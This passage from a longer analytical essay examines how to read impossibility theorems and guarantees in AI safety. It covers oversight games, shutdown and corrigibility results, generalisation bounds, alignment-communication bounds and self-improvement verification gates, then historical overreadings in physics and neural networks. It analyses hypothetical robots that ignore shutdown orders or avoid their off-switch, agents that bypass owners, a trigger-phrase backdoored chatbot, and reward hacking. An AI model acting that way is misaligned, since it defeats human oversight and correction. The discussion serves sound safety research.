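The burden of asking is harder to remove. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be safe but useless, so a good one will sometimes act without asking. This burden also adds to the effect of the owner's mistakes. In the example with +10 and −15, deferring is worth 6.9 if the owner errs 10% of the time, and 6 if the owner never errs but asking lowers the value by 2. In either case, deferring is better than acting at once. With both problems together, deferring is worth only 4.9, which is less than acting at once, so the robot stops asking. A reader who weakened only one assumption at a time would miss this.

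Recent work builds such costs into the model. *The Oversight Game* (2025) is about when to use limited human oversight. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the AI and the human each have private information, and both asking and checking have a cost. If the AI asks and the human trusts it without checking, they lose the cost of asking. If the human checks, they gain only if the correction is worth more than both costs. Asking can still be useful because the request may reveal what the AI has seen, as in the file example.

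Agrawal and colleagues study robots that work together. If the value of two robots' actions is the sum of their separate values, the pair defers exactly when each robot would defer alone. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because a small bonus for acting together can make two robots that would each have deferred bypass their owner. Suppose each robot's action has a mean value of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, and β is 9. The threshold is then 100/18, or about 5.6, so each robot defers on its own. Now suppose the two actions earn an extra 1 when both go ahead. If one robot acts, the other's action has a mean value of 6, which is above the threshold, so it also acts without asking.

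### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

In all these variants the robot understands its situation, even if its information is incomplete. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers programming errors. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely sets of preferences the owner has. There is a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the robot believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

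The faulty robot prefers the risky action whichever of the two possible sets of preferences the owner has. An order to do something else or to shut down gives it information about those preferences, but this information can't change its choice, so it ignores the order. One time in 20, the robot is faulty and the risky action reduces the result by 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the robot could ever gain.

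The earlier theorems do not cover this case because they assume that the robot's beliefs about the owner are correct. Carey points out that people want a shutdown button for when everything else has gone wrong, including the robot's beliefs. The assumption is therefore most likely to fail when the owner most needs the theorems' conclusion to hold. Any guarantee is worth checking for this problem, because an assumption that holds 99% of the time is little help if all the emergencies fall in the other 1%.

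In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something the owner cares about is less obedient than it should be, while one whose model includes irrelevant considerations is more obedient. It is therefore safer for designers to include too much than too little. Milli and colleagues also suggest a trial period in which the robot always obeys and checks how well its model explains the orders. If the model explains them badly, the robot keeps obeying. Carey replies that some errors would pass this check. A robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one would count every order as correctly predicted, then choose the bad action.

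*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* takes a more optimistic view. It notes that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that the robots in its examples tend to fail by pausing or asking again rather than by carrying out a plan the owner rejected. This is somewhat reassuring about repeated decisions and costs, but not about Carey's robot, which carries out the rejected plan.

One response is to rely less on the robot's beliefs. If Carey's robot has a hard-coded switch, the owner can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which raises the average result to 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the switch works if it can. Carey therefore wants a small, verified shutdown module that the robot has no incentive to remove. Proofs about such software also rest on assumptions, such as that the hardware works.

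Newer work also changes what counts as shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lets the robot either cause or block its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) replaces the button with any request to shut down, and specifies when the agent must comply. It also lets an agent encourage people to shut it down when its own actions would lead to catastrophe, which earlier definitions ruled out.

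*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of ranked objectives is enough to make an agent corrigible in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. The agent doesn't need to be uncertain about human preferences, so becoming more confident gives it no reason to stop deferring. But much of the conclusion is built into the objectives, so the assumption to test is that training can give a real system those objectives, in that order of priority.

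## Checking whether the quantities matter in practice

A theorem can have a correct proof and realistic assumptions and still be useless. For example, a proof that a warehouse robot's chance of hitting a person this year is at most 1.4 is vacuous, because no probability is above 1. Other theorems contain constants that nobody has estimated. For example, a theorem might bound the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor by C × R. If R were one in a million and C were a million, the bound would be 1 and would exclude nothing. Others describe an infinite limit. A proof that a robot's collision rate approaches zero as its experience grows without limit is consistent with any number of collisions in its first ten years.

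The same check exposes all these problems: put realistic numbers into the result and see what it excludes.

### Three million trials without a failure

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a million, this chance falls to 5% at

n ≈ ln 20 / 0.000001 ≈ 3.0 million

A company that runs 3 million trials without a failure has shown, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a million. The 95% means a system with a failure rate of one in a million or more would pass such a test at most one time in 20. If one trial fails, the company needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim.

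This bound is easy to adapt because n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n. The acceptable failure rate depends on the use. A service that handles a billion requests a day could pass the test and still fail 500 times a day.

The trials also have to resemble the situations that matter. Running 100 prompts 30,000 times each gives 3 million trials but covers only 100 prompts. Trials with ordinary requests don't cover deliberate attacks, and a model that detects tests may behave differently in real use.

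### Generalisation bounds for neural networks

A developer might hope to skip the new trials, since the system has already met a huge number of examples in training. But training selects a model because it does well on those examples, so its record on them is too flattering. A generalisation bound limits how much worse the model can do on new examples from the same source. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, give one of the simplest. For error rates it is

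error on new examples − error on training examples ≤ √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

Here m is the number of independent training examples, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. P is the probability we assign to the model before seeing the data. If we favour models with short descriptions, ln(1/P) is about 0.69b for a model that takes b bits to write down.

Large networks have very long descriptions. For a network with a million 32-bit parameters, 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, the formula limits the gap to 1,360 percentage points. If someone could compress the same network to 1,000 bits, the limit would be about 8 points. Even a prompt can be too long. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that the number of possible prompts can make bounds vacuous when there are few examples. If a developer uses 100 examples to choose a prompt of 20 tokens (words or word pieces)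 from a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit is 105 points.

Much of the progress on generalization bounds has come from shorter descriptions of the trained models. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) did the same for language models with nearly a billion parameters, but only by compressing them so much that they performed far worse. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counted tokens instead of whole documents as data points. With far more data points, the models needed less compression, and the bounds are non-vacuous for models as large as LLaMA2-70B.

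"Non-vacuous" bounds vary widely in strength, however. One way to compare them is by the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain about the next one. For a model that guesses at random from its whole vocabulary, this number is about 50,000. In a typical case that Finzi and colleagues work through, it is about 7 on the training text, and the bound guarantees at most about 45 on new text, which is loose but informative. For the small model GPT-2, the bound in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) is about 29,000, which is barely better than guessing but also counts as non-vacuous.

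The bound from Finzi and colleagues covers only the next token after a passage from the training data, not the longer texts that a model writes itself. A newer result is about whether whole answers are right, which is closer to what users care about. It concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the model for correct ones. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

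The starting model already existed, so only the change made to it in training counts towards the length of the description. Zhu and colleagues first trained a copy with a large change, then trained a second copy, with a tiny change, to imitate the first. With about 456,000 mathematics questions, a change of 7,000 bits (less than a kilobyte) lowers their bound on accuracy by about 7 percentage points. At 95% confidence, their bounds were 9 to 51 points above the starting model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the trained model's measured accuracy. When they used a standard method that makes larger changes, the bounds were vacuous.

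These bounds help explain why training works on new examples, but they are an inefficient way to certify a particular system. A test on 10,000 fresh questions has a margin of error of 1.2 percentage points, whatever the size of the network, because nobody used those questions to choose the model. The difference is much greater for rare failures. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes 3 million fresh trials without a failure. Showing it from the training examples instead takes about 4.9 billion examples without a failure, if the change takes 7,000 bits to describe.

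Neither method covers new conditions. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds fail on questions from a different source unless someone has labelled examples from that source, which amounts to running a fresh test. Suppose a chatbot behaves well in ordinary conversations but helps with crimes whenever a certain phrase appears. If the phrase almost never occurs in the training source, the chatbot can satisfy every bound in this section.

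### How much communication agreement needs

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much people and AI systems must communicate before they agree. Its model has N agents and M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and private information, and exchange messages. They agree once every pair's expected scores differ by at most ε on every objective, with probability above 1 − δ. The model assumes perfectly rational agents with unlimited computing power, so real ones should find agreement harder.

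The main lower bound is a worst-case result. For some objectives and starting beliefs, every way of communicating needs at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits

"On the order of" leaves out a constant, which the proof in an earlier version gives. According to *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), each pair of agents needs at least log₂((1 − δ)/2ε) bits per objective. For one person, one AI system, 1,000 objectives, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is about 5,600 bits, roughly a paragraph of text. A million objectives would take about as much text as a novel.

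Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. But the bound grows only in proportion to the number of objectives, M, so the conclusion holds only if M is enormous. Nayebi considers a separate objective for every state of the world. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a state, there are 2^100 objectives, which is more than anyone could communicate. No person could hold 2^100 unrelated preferences either. The theorem provides no evidence that human values have that many separate parts, which is a modelling claim.

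The factor N² may also make the minimum number of bits much too high for large groups. The 2025 proof adds up the bits for every pair of agents, as if each message could serve only one pair. But Nayebi's agents broadcast their messages, so 100 agents who each send one message inform all 4,950 pairs. This does not affect the example with one person and one AI system.

Nayebi also proves that agreement is possible, and describes the upper and lower bounds as closely matched, up to polynomial terms, for some kinds of communication. But those terms can be large. For two agents and one objective, with the same ε and δ as before, the upper bound is more than 500 million messages even ignoring its constant, while the general lower bound is 6 bits.

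The most striking number in the paper is an upper bound on how long one particular procedure could take for agents with limited computing power. Even with one objective and ε = δ = 1/2, Nayebi calculates a bound far greater than the number of atoms in the universe. This does not show that the procedure needs that long, or that every other procedure is slow. For the same ε and δ, the general lower bound is log₂(0.5/1) = −1 bit, so it rules out no procedure.

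Two further lower bounds depend on the number of possible states, which can be astronomically large. The first applies only if the agents begin by reconciling their prior beliefs in a specific way, and if no single bit changes those beliefs much. The second concerns agents that learn by sampling, and resembles the trial-count calculation because a situation that comes up once in a million samples takes about a million samples to find. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores in ways its designers did not intend, is inevitable somewhere in a large enough space of states. How much a rare situation matters depends on whether attackers, or the system itself, search for it. Nayebi's advice to concentrate oversight on the states where failures would be most harmful makes sense in either case.

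Some readers object that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, already supplies most of the information about human values, so people would only need to communicate a short pointer to what the model has learned. Nayebi replies that the lower bound still applies, because it counts the bits at whatever stage they are supplied, including pretraining.

Under this reply, the theorem still holds but loses much of its practical importance. A training set of 30 trillion tokens can hold nearly 500 trillion bits, over 80 million times the minimum for a million objectives. Most of those bits have nothing to do with values, and a model may learn what people value but still not act on it. Even so, the amount of communication does not seem to be the main obstacle for any plausible number of objectives. Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives, such as the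 ranked ones in the theorem about corrigible agents. That may well be wise, but mainly because a short list is easier to specify and test.

### Self-improvement without end

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers an AI system that keeps proposing changes to itself, and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and tₙ the chance that the gate accepts it if it is safe. Scrivens sets two conditions for an endless sequence of changes:

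- **Bounded risk:** δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … is finite.
- **Unbounded utility:** t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + … is infinite, so the gate never effectively stops accepting safe changes.

The impossibility theorem applies to gates that classify changes by their features, when safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features. Such a gate can accept fewer unsafe changes only by also accepting fewer safe ones. Scrivens proves that it cannot meet both conditions if δₙ shrinks like 1/nᵖ with p > 1, for example 1/n². But the theorem does not rule out every way of allocating the risk. Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier may meet both conditions if δₙ shrinks more slowly, like 1/(n (ln n)²).

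For a finite sequence, the two conditions are no use. A sum of a million probabilities is always finite, so every gate meets the first condition and no gate meets the second. What remains is a separate theorem about the largest number of safe changes that a classifier can accept. If the classifier's scores for safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of equal width, the maximum is

N × Φ(Φ⁻¹(B/N) + s)

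N is the number of proposed changes, and s is the distance between the average scores of safe and unsafe changes, measured in standard deviations. Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. B is the total risk allowed. If all N changes were unsafe, a gate with B = 1 would accept one on average. The maximum is the average number the gate would accept if all N were safe.

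With s = 1 and B = 1, the maximum is about 9 out of 100 changes, but only 87 out of a million. Scrivens compares the 87 with about 500,000 for a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe. The comparison depends heavily on s:

| Separation s | Chance that a safe change scores higher than an unsafe one | Most safe changes accepted out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 53% | about 2 |
| 1 | 76% | 87 |
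| 3 | 98% | about 40,000 |
| 5 | 99.98% | about 597,000 |

Scrivens reports separations of 0.06 to 0.09 in three physical systems. A classifier with so little separation is almost useless as a gate, and the theorem quantifies this. But with a separation (s) of 5, the classifier can accept more safe changes than the proving gate in Scrivens's comparison. Scrivens emphasises that the maximum eventually grows more slowly than any power of N, the number of changes. This is true for every s, but with s = 5 the maximum for a trillion changes is still about 21 billion.

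The proving gate starts from a verified version of the system and accepts any new version whose parameters are within a set distance of the verified ones. That distance is the safety margin divided by L, a limit on how fast behaviour can change as the parameters change. If L is correct, no accepted change can use up the margin, so the gate never accepts an unsafe version. A classifier could apply the same rule if its features included the distance from the verified version. Safe and unsafe changes would then no longer overlap near that version, so the impossibility theorem would not apply. The contrast between the two gates therefore comes from the information they use.

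The allowed distance can also be very small. For a model the size of Qwen-7B, Scrivens calculates that about two training steps fit within it. Someone then has to verify a new starting point before the system can go further. The second condition defines utility as the number of accepted changes, so a gate could meet it by accepting tiny changes forever while the system hardly improved.

In an experiment on GPT-2, Scrivens estimated L from samples instead of proving a value for it, so the guarantee depends on that estimate. All 50 changes tested within the allowed distance were safe, but 50 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 6%. Of 100 changes tested beyond that distance, 92 were also safe.

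## Impossibility theorems that were read too broadly

Experts have sometimes taken an impossibility theorem to show much more than it proves. Three cases, two from physics and one from computing, are old enough that we know how they turned out. The mathematics was correct in all three, but people drew the wrong conclusions from it.

### Choosing what to give up

Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, treats an impossibility theorem in physics as a contradiction with five elements: a goal, such as finding a certain kind of theory; physical assumptions; a mathematical structure that represents them; a framework, which may be pure mathematics, a particular theory or a simplified model; and background assumptions that the derivation did not use. The physical assumptions, mathematical structure and framework together have consequences that conflict with the goal or the background assumptions.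 Resolving the contradiction requires giving up at least one element, but logic alone does not determine which.

Readers can ask a question about each element. The last column shows the analysis applied to the theorem that no warehouse robot can deliver in every round forever.

| Element | Question to ask | In the robot theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Would something weaker do? | Delivering in every round, forever |
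| Physical assumptions | What evidence supports each one? | Every delivery uses charge, and only the charger restores it |
| Mathematical structure | Would a more general one change the result? | Time comes in rounds, and the robot does one thing in each |
| Framework | Does the result carry over to other settings? | A model of a single robot |
| Background assumptions | Does the conflict depend on a fact from outside the derivation? | No battery holds unlimited charge |

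The owner can accept fewer deliveries or swap batteries, but can also question the mathematical structure, an option that is easy to overlook. If the charger is in the loading bay, the robot can charge for part of every round while staff load the next parcel.

When faced with an impossibility theorem, people tend to give up the goal, because nobody has achieved it yet and the theorem's other elements look like established science. But the support for those elements varies a lot. Experiments support the conservation of energy, for example, but they can rarely show that one mathematical structure is right and a more general one is unnecessary. Dardashti therefore recommends treating a new impossibility theorem at first as a guide to what to try next. In 1981 Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that particles such as neutrinos cannot be simulated on a lattice, a grid of points that physicists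 use for calculations. In 1992 David Kaplan got around the theorem by adding a dimension to the grid.

Most of Dardashti's examples are theorems that physicists eventually found a way around, so they do not show how often this happens. Other impossibility theorems, including some about computer networks, have held up for decades. Dardashti accepts that a theorem becomes more convincing as attempts to get around it fail.

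### Von Neumann's argument against hidden variables

Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probabilities of a measurement's results. Some physicists hoped this was due to missing information, as with a coin toss, and that "hidden variables" fixed every result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a theorem that many physicists took to rule out such variables.

One of its assumptions is about averages. For any two quantities R and S,

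average of (R + S) = average of R + average of S

This is obvious if we can measure R and S together, because we get their sum by adding the two results. Von Neumann also applied the rule to quantities that nobody can measure together. He applied it both to the ordinary states of quantum mechanics and to hypothetical states in which hidden variables fix every result.

Electron spin shows why this matters. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives +1 or −1. Let X and Y be the spin along two perpendicular directions. Their sum X + Y is √2 times the spin along the diagonal between them, so measuring it gives either +√2 or −√2. Measuring X, Y and X + Y requires magnets at three different angles, and nobody can use all three on the same electron at once.

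If hidden variables fix every result, the average of X in such a state is its fixed value, and the same goes for Y and X + Y. The rule then requires two numbers that are each +1 or −1 to add up to +1.41 or −1.41, but they can only add up to −2, 0 or 2. So no state can both fix every result and obey the rule.

Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, showed that hidden variables do not have to obey it. The physicist John Bell built a small model in which a hidden number λ, equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, fixes the result of every spin measurement. For an electron whose spin points along the X direction, the model gives:

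| λ | Share of electrons | X | Y | X + Y, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to −0.35 | 15% | +1 | −1 | −1.41 |
| −0.35 to 0 | 35% | +1 | −1 | +1.41 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 50% | +1 | +1 | +1.41 |
| Average | | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The values of X and Y don't add up to the measured value of X + Y in any row, but the averages do add up, and the share of electrons with each result is exactly what quantum mechanics predicts. Quantum mechanics requires this additivity only for averages over all the electrons, so there was no reason to require it for each value of λ. Bell attached no physical meaning to λ, since he only needed to show that a hidden-variable model could reproduce the quantum predictions.

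The philosopher and mathematician Grete Hermann had made much the same objection in 1935. She wrote that the proof depends entirely on the rule about averages (Mermin and Schack, 2018, *Homer nodded*), and pointed out that the rule might fail for a group of particles picked out by some feature that physicists had not yet discovered. In 1952 the physicist David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that reproduces the predictions of quantum mechanics. Still, Jauch and Piron (1963), in *Can Hidden Variables be Excluded in Quantum Mechanics?*, offered a strengthened version of von Neumann's theorem and called his original answer "rather decisive". Bell rejected their version too, because it also required hidden variables to have a property that only the averages need.

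Bell then examined a harder case, a result by the mathematician Andrew Gleason. It seems to exclude hidden variables for any system at least slightly more complex than a single electron's spin, and it uses the rule only for quantities that can be measured together. Bell found that it also relies on an unstated assumption, that the result for one quantity does not depend on what else the apparatus measures at the same time. Different combinations of quantities need different equipment, so the result might well depend on the combination. In Bohm's theory, for example, a particle at rest in a closed box can show a large momentum when measured, because the measurement sets it moving.

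### What von Neumann meant

In *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell* (2018), first published in 1993, Mermin called von Neumann's assumption "silly". He wrote that physicists ignored Hermann and went on citing the proof for a third of a century. Several later writers think his criticism is unfair to von Neumann.

Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, reads the rule about averages as a definition. If nobody can measure X and Y together, it is unclear what "X + Y" means, so on Bub's reading von Neumann defined it as the quantity whose average is always the average of X plus the average of Y. In Bell's model this quantity is 0 for half the electrons and 2 for the other half. No measurement gives these values, since the diagonal magnet gives only ±1.41. On this reading, von Neumann proved only the narrower result that hidden values cannot correspond to measurable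 quantities in the way quantum mechanics requires. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, agrees, and notes that von Neumann thought it an exaggeration to claim that the theorem had ruled out causality.

Mermin and Schack reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines X + Y, through the mathematical operators that represent X and Y. If so, the rule about averages is an additional claim that can be false. They think von Neumann overlooked this and blamed the wrong assumptions when he concluded that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" for hidden variables to exist. The argument continues in *von Neumann's Theorem Revisited* (2021), which sides with Bub and Dieks, and *Hidden Variables* (2024), which also defends von Neumann.

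Both sides of the dispute accept that the theorem does not rule out Bohm's theory. Whether the rule is an assumption or a definition, it limits the theorem to one kind of hidden variable, so the dispute matters little for judging what the theorem excludes.

According to Dieks, Niels Bohr, Werner Heisenberg and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker all read Hermann's 1933 manuscript, so not everyone ignored Hermann. Von Weizsäcker conceded that the mathematics alone could not rule out a deterministic theory, but thought there were strong physical reasons to doubt one. Hermann came to agree, and the published essay argued that nobody needed to look for hidden variables. Hermann had also accused von Neumann of assuming what he set out to prove. Reichenberger (2024), in *Grete Hermann's ethical philosophy of physics*, reports that Hermann was willing to drop this charge after an exchange with the historian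 Max Jammer in 1968. Hermann wrote that the important point was that von Neumann had drawn his conclusion too hastily.

People can also overread the corrections. *Provability of Consistency* (2026), a paper on logic, quotes Dieks in support of the standard story that Bell exposed an obvious blunder, but Dieks summarises that story to dispute it. Bell also proved a much stronger theorem about hidden variables, and experiments testing it led to the 2022 Nobel Prize in physics. *Quantum Analytical Mechanics* (2025) criticises the Nobel committee for describing the theorem as a limit on what any hidden variables could do. The limit applies only to local ones, which roughly means that nothing done to one particle instantly affects another far away. Bohm's theory, which is not local, exceeds it. The theorem's relevance also depends on the goal. Even if no local theory can replace quantum mechanics,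 an ordinary computer may still be able to simulate the same measurements.

### The Coleman–Mandula theorem

A symmetry in physics is a change that leaves the laws the same. External symmetries involve space and time, such as moving or rotating a whole experiment. Internal symmetries involve the kinds of particle. For example, exchanging protons and neutrons makes almost no difference to the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together. In the early 1960s physicists hoped to find a larger symmetry that mixed external and internal ones. It might have explained why protons and neutrons have slightly different masses, and would have put particles with different spins into a single family.

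Dardashti describes a series of theorems that seemed to end this hope. McGlinn proved the first in 1964, and others soon weakened its assumptions. O'Raifeartaigh's 1965 version allowed some mixed symmetries mathematically, but they made no physical sense. One kind needed more than the four dimensions of space and time. The derivation did not exclude extra dimensions, so this kind conflicted with a background assumption.

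Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula published the best-known theorem in 1967. They assumed, among other things, that there are only finitely many kinds of particle below any given mass, and that particles scatter off each other at almost all energies. Under these conditions, any overall symmetry consists of the external and internal symmetries, with neither affecting the other. Most physicists trying to combine the two gave up, even though they knew of difficulties with some of the stated assumptions.

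The assumption that turned out to matter was unstated. Coleman and Mandula represented symmetries with a Lie algebra, the standard structure for the purpose. Its elements are tiny changes, such as a very small rotation. For any two elements A and B, a Lie algebra also contains

AB − BA

which measures how much the order of the two changes matters. A graded Lie algebra is more general. Some of its elements are "odd", and for two odd elements it contains AB + BA instead.

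Supersymmetry uses this freedom. Its odd elements turn bosons, such as particles of light, into fermions, such as electrons, and fermions into bosons. If A and B are suitable odd elements, AB + BA is a shift in space or time. The same symmetry therefore includes both changing a particle's kind and moving it, which the theorem had seemed to exclude.

Three groups discovered supersymmetry independently: Yuri Golfand and Evgeni Likhtman in Moscow in 1971, Volkov and Akulov in Kharkov in 1972, and Wess and Zumino in 1974. None of them was trying to combine internal and external symmetries. Volkov and Akulov wanted to describe the neutrino, while Wess and Zumino were extending an idea from string theory to four dimensions. None of their first papers cited the theorem. Wess and Zumino mentioned it in a footnote to their second paper, where they wrote that their model seemed to violate such theorems,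 probably because of an unusual kind of algebra.

Mathematicians had been writing about graded Lie algebras since the mid-1950s, so the way around Coleman and Mandula's theorem was available before they published it. By then, physicists had been weakening their stated assumptions for three years, but they kept the Lie algebra because it was built into their notation and not listed as an assumption.

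The Coleman-Mandula theorem was still useful once its scope was clear. *All Possible Generators of Supersymmetries of the S-Matrix* (Haag, Łopuszański and Sohnius, 1975) proved a version that includes supersymmetries and found that very few kinds are possible. *Coleman-Mandula theorem* (Mandula, 2015) describes the original as a theorem about "Lie group symmetries". Finding an exception to it showed only that supersymmetry is mathematically possible, and experiments have not found the partner particles it predicts.

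### *Perceptrons*

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to classify patterns. A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Its learning rule adjusts the weights after each mistake and always finds weights that work if any exist.

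Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proved in their book *Perceptrons* (1969) that for many tasks there are none. The best-known example is exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The perceptron then has to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ > t.
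- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ > t.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

The second and third conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is greater than t. This contradicts the last condition.

A second layer solves the problem. Let unit A output 1 if the two inputs add up to more than 0.5, and unit B output 1 if they add up to more than 1.5. A detects at least one 1, and B detects two. A final unit that outputs 1 if A − B is more than 0.5 then computes exclusive-or:

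| Inputs | A | B | A − B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 or 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This was already known in 1969, because Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in the 1940s that networks of such units can compute any logical function of their inputs.

Minsky and Papert's main theorems cover more powerful machines. Suppose a perceptron takes as input an image of n points, each black or white. Before it adds anything up, it may compute any number of features of the image, however complicated, as long as each feature depends on at most k points. One theorem is that such a machine can determine whether the number of black points is odd only if k = n, so at least one feature must depend on every point in the image.

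The proof averages the machine's total over every way of rearranging the points. Rearranging them does not change how many are black, so the averaged machine still gives the right answers, and its total depends only on m, the number of black points. Because each feature depends on at most k points, this total is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m goes from 0 to n, the right answer switches between "even" and "odd" n times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least n.

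Minsky and Papert also proved that no fixed k is enough to tell whether a figure is in one piece on images of every size. These theorems are still true, but they concern machines that add up their features in a single step. A network with more layers can take the exclusive-or of the first two points, then of that result and the third point, and so on. This procedure determines whether the number of black points is odd, although no part of the network handles more than two values at once.

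Minsky and Papert had only a conjecture about networks with many layers. Their "intuitive judgment" was that the extension to more layers was "sterile", and they called confirming or rejecting this an important research problem. They had reason to doubt the extension because nobody had a good way to train the earlier layers. If the final answer was wrong, it was unclear which of the earlier weights to change.

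Backpropagation solves this by replacing the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that calculus can be used to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. Several people had developed versions of it by the 1970s. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986, and exclusive-or was one of the problems their networks learned. Minsky and Papert had suggested that a powerful convergence theorem might prove them wrong. Backpropagation had no such theorem, because it can get stuck on bad weights, but it worked well enough in practice. In the expanded 1988 edition of their book, Minsky and Papert still doubted that success on small problems would carry over to large ones. The doubt was reasonable then, but later networks have succeeded on large problems.

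Neural network research in the United States was already declining when *Perceptrons* came out, according to the sociologist Mikel Olazaran's 1996 study of the controversy. Several of the leading American groups had run into difficulties or moved to other work, and funders increasingly favoured symbolic AI, which builds programs out of explicit rules and symbols. People then interpreted the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end, which helped justify the shift. Minsky and Papert, who wrote the book and were hardly neutral, said that progress had nearly stopped for lack of good theory. The book probably made it harder to fund neural networks in the 1970s, but its effect is difficult to separate from the earlier decline, so the popular claim that it destroyed their funding for more than a decade is too simple. Some researchers in Japan, Finland and the United States kept working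 on neural networks.

### How the overreadings ended

| Theorem | What got round it | Years between them |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1932 | Bohm's theory, 1952 | 20 |
| Coleman–Mandula, 1967 | Supersymmetry, 1971 | 4 |
| *Perceptrons*, 1969 | Widespread use of backpropagation, from 1986 | 17 |

These gaps are only a rough measure of how long each overreading lasted. Jauch and Piron still called von Neumann's answer decisive 11 years after Bohm's theory appeared, and it took Bell's paper, 34 years after the theorem, to change most physicists' minds. For supersymmetry, three years passed before anyone pointed out the conflict with Coleman and Mandula's theorem. We also can't tell from three famous cases how long overreadings usually last.

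In all three cases, a working example did more to change opinion than criticism of the theorem did. Hermann's main objection to von Neumann's argument, made in 1935, was sound but had very little effect. Bell later recalled that Bohm's papers, in which he "saw the impossible done", convinced him that something was wrong with the argument. The theorems in *Perceptrons* were right and its conjecture was clearly labelled as one, so there was no error to expose. Only a multilayer network that learned could show that the conjecture was wrong.

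This makes overreadings hard to correct, because people rarely try to build what they believe is impossible. The shortest of the three overreadings ended quickly partly because the inventors of supersymmetry were working on other problems, and the theorem gave them no reason to stop. So when nobody has found a way round an impossibility theorem, it matters how many people have tried.

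## Impossibility theorems that were respected or ignored

The opposite mistake is to promise something that a theorem rules out. Researchers in distributed computing, where several computers cooperate over a network, have made both mistakes, and some have learned to use impossibility theorems well. In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Lynch (1989) surveyed the field's impossibility proofs and asked what good they are, since they don't allow computers to do anything new.

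The most obvious use of an impossibility theorem is to show developers when to stop trying. Lynch expected most of them to keep trying anyway, often sensibly, because their goals are flexible. A developer who can't build a system that always works may accept one that works with high enough probability. The theorem is still useful because the developer now has to state more clearly what the system achieves.

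Impossibility proofs also expose assumptions that engineers take for granted. Lynch and two colleagues proved that certain protocols cannot deliver messages reliably over an unreliable channel. The proof relied on a limit on how many packets a message takes in the best case, which looked like a technicality. Other researchers then found a protocol that works without the limit, although it sends more and more packets for each new message. Lynch's guesses about whether a problem had a solution were wrong about half the time, so it makes sense to alternate between looking for an impossibility proof and looking for a solution, as Lynch did.

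### Agreement between computers that may crash

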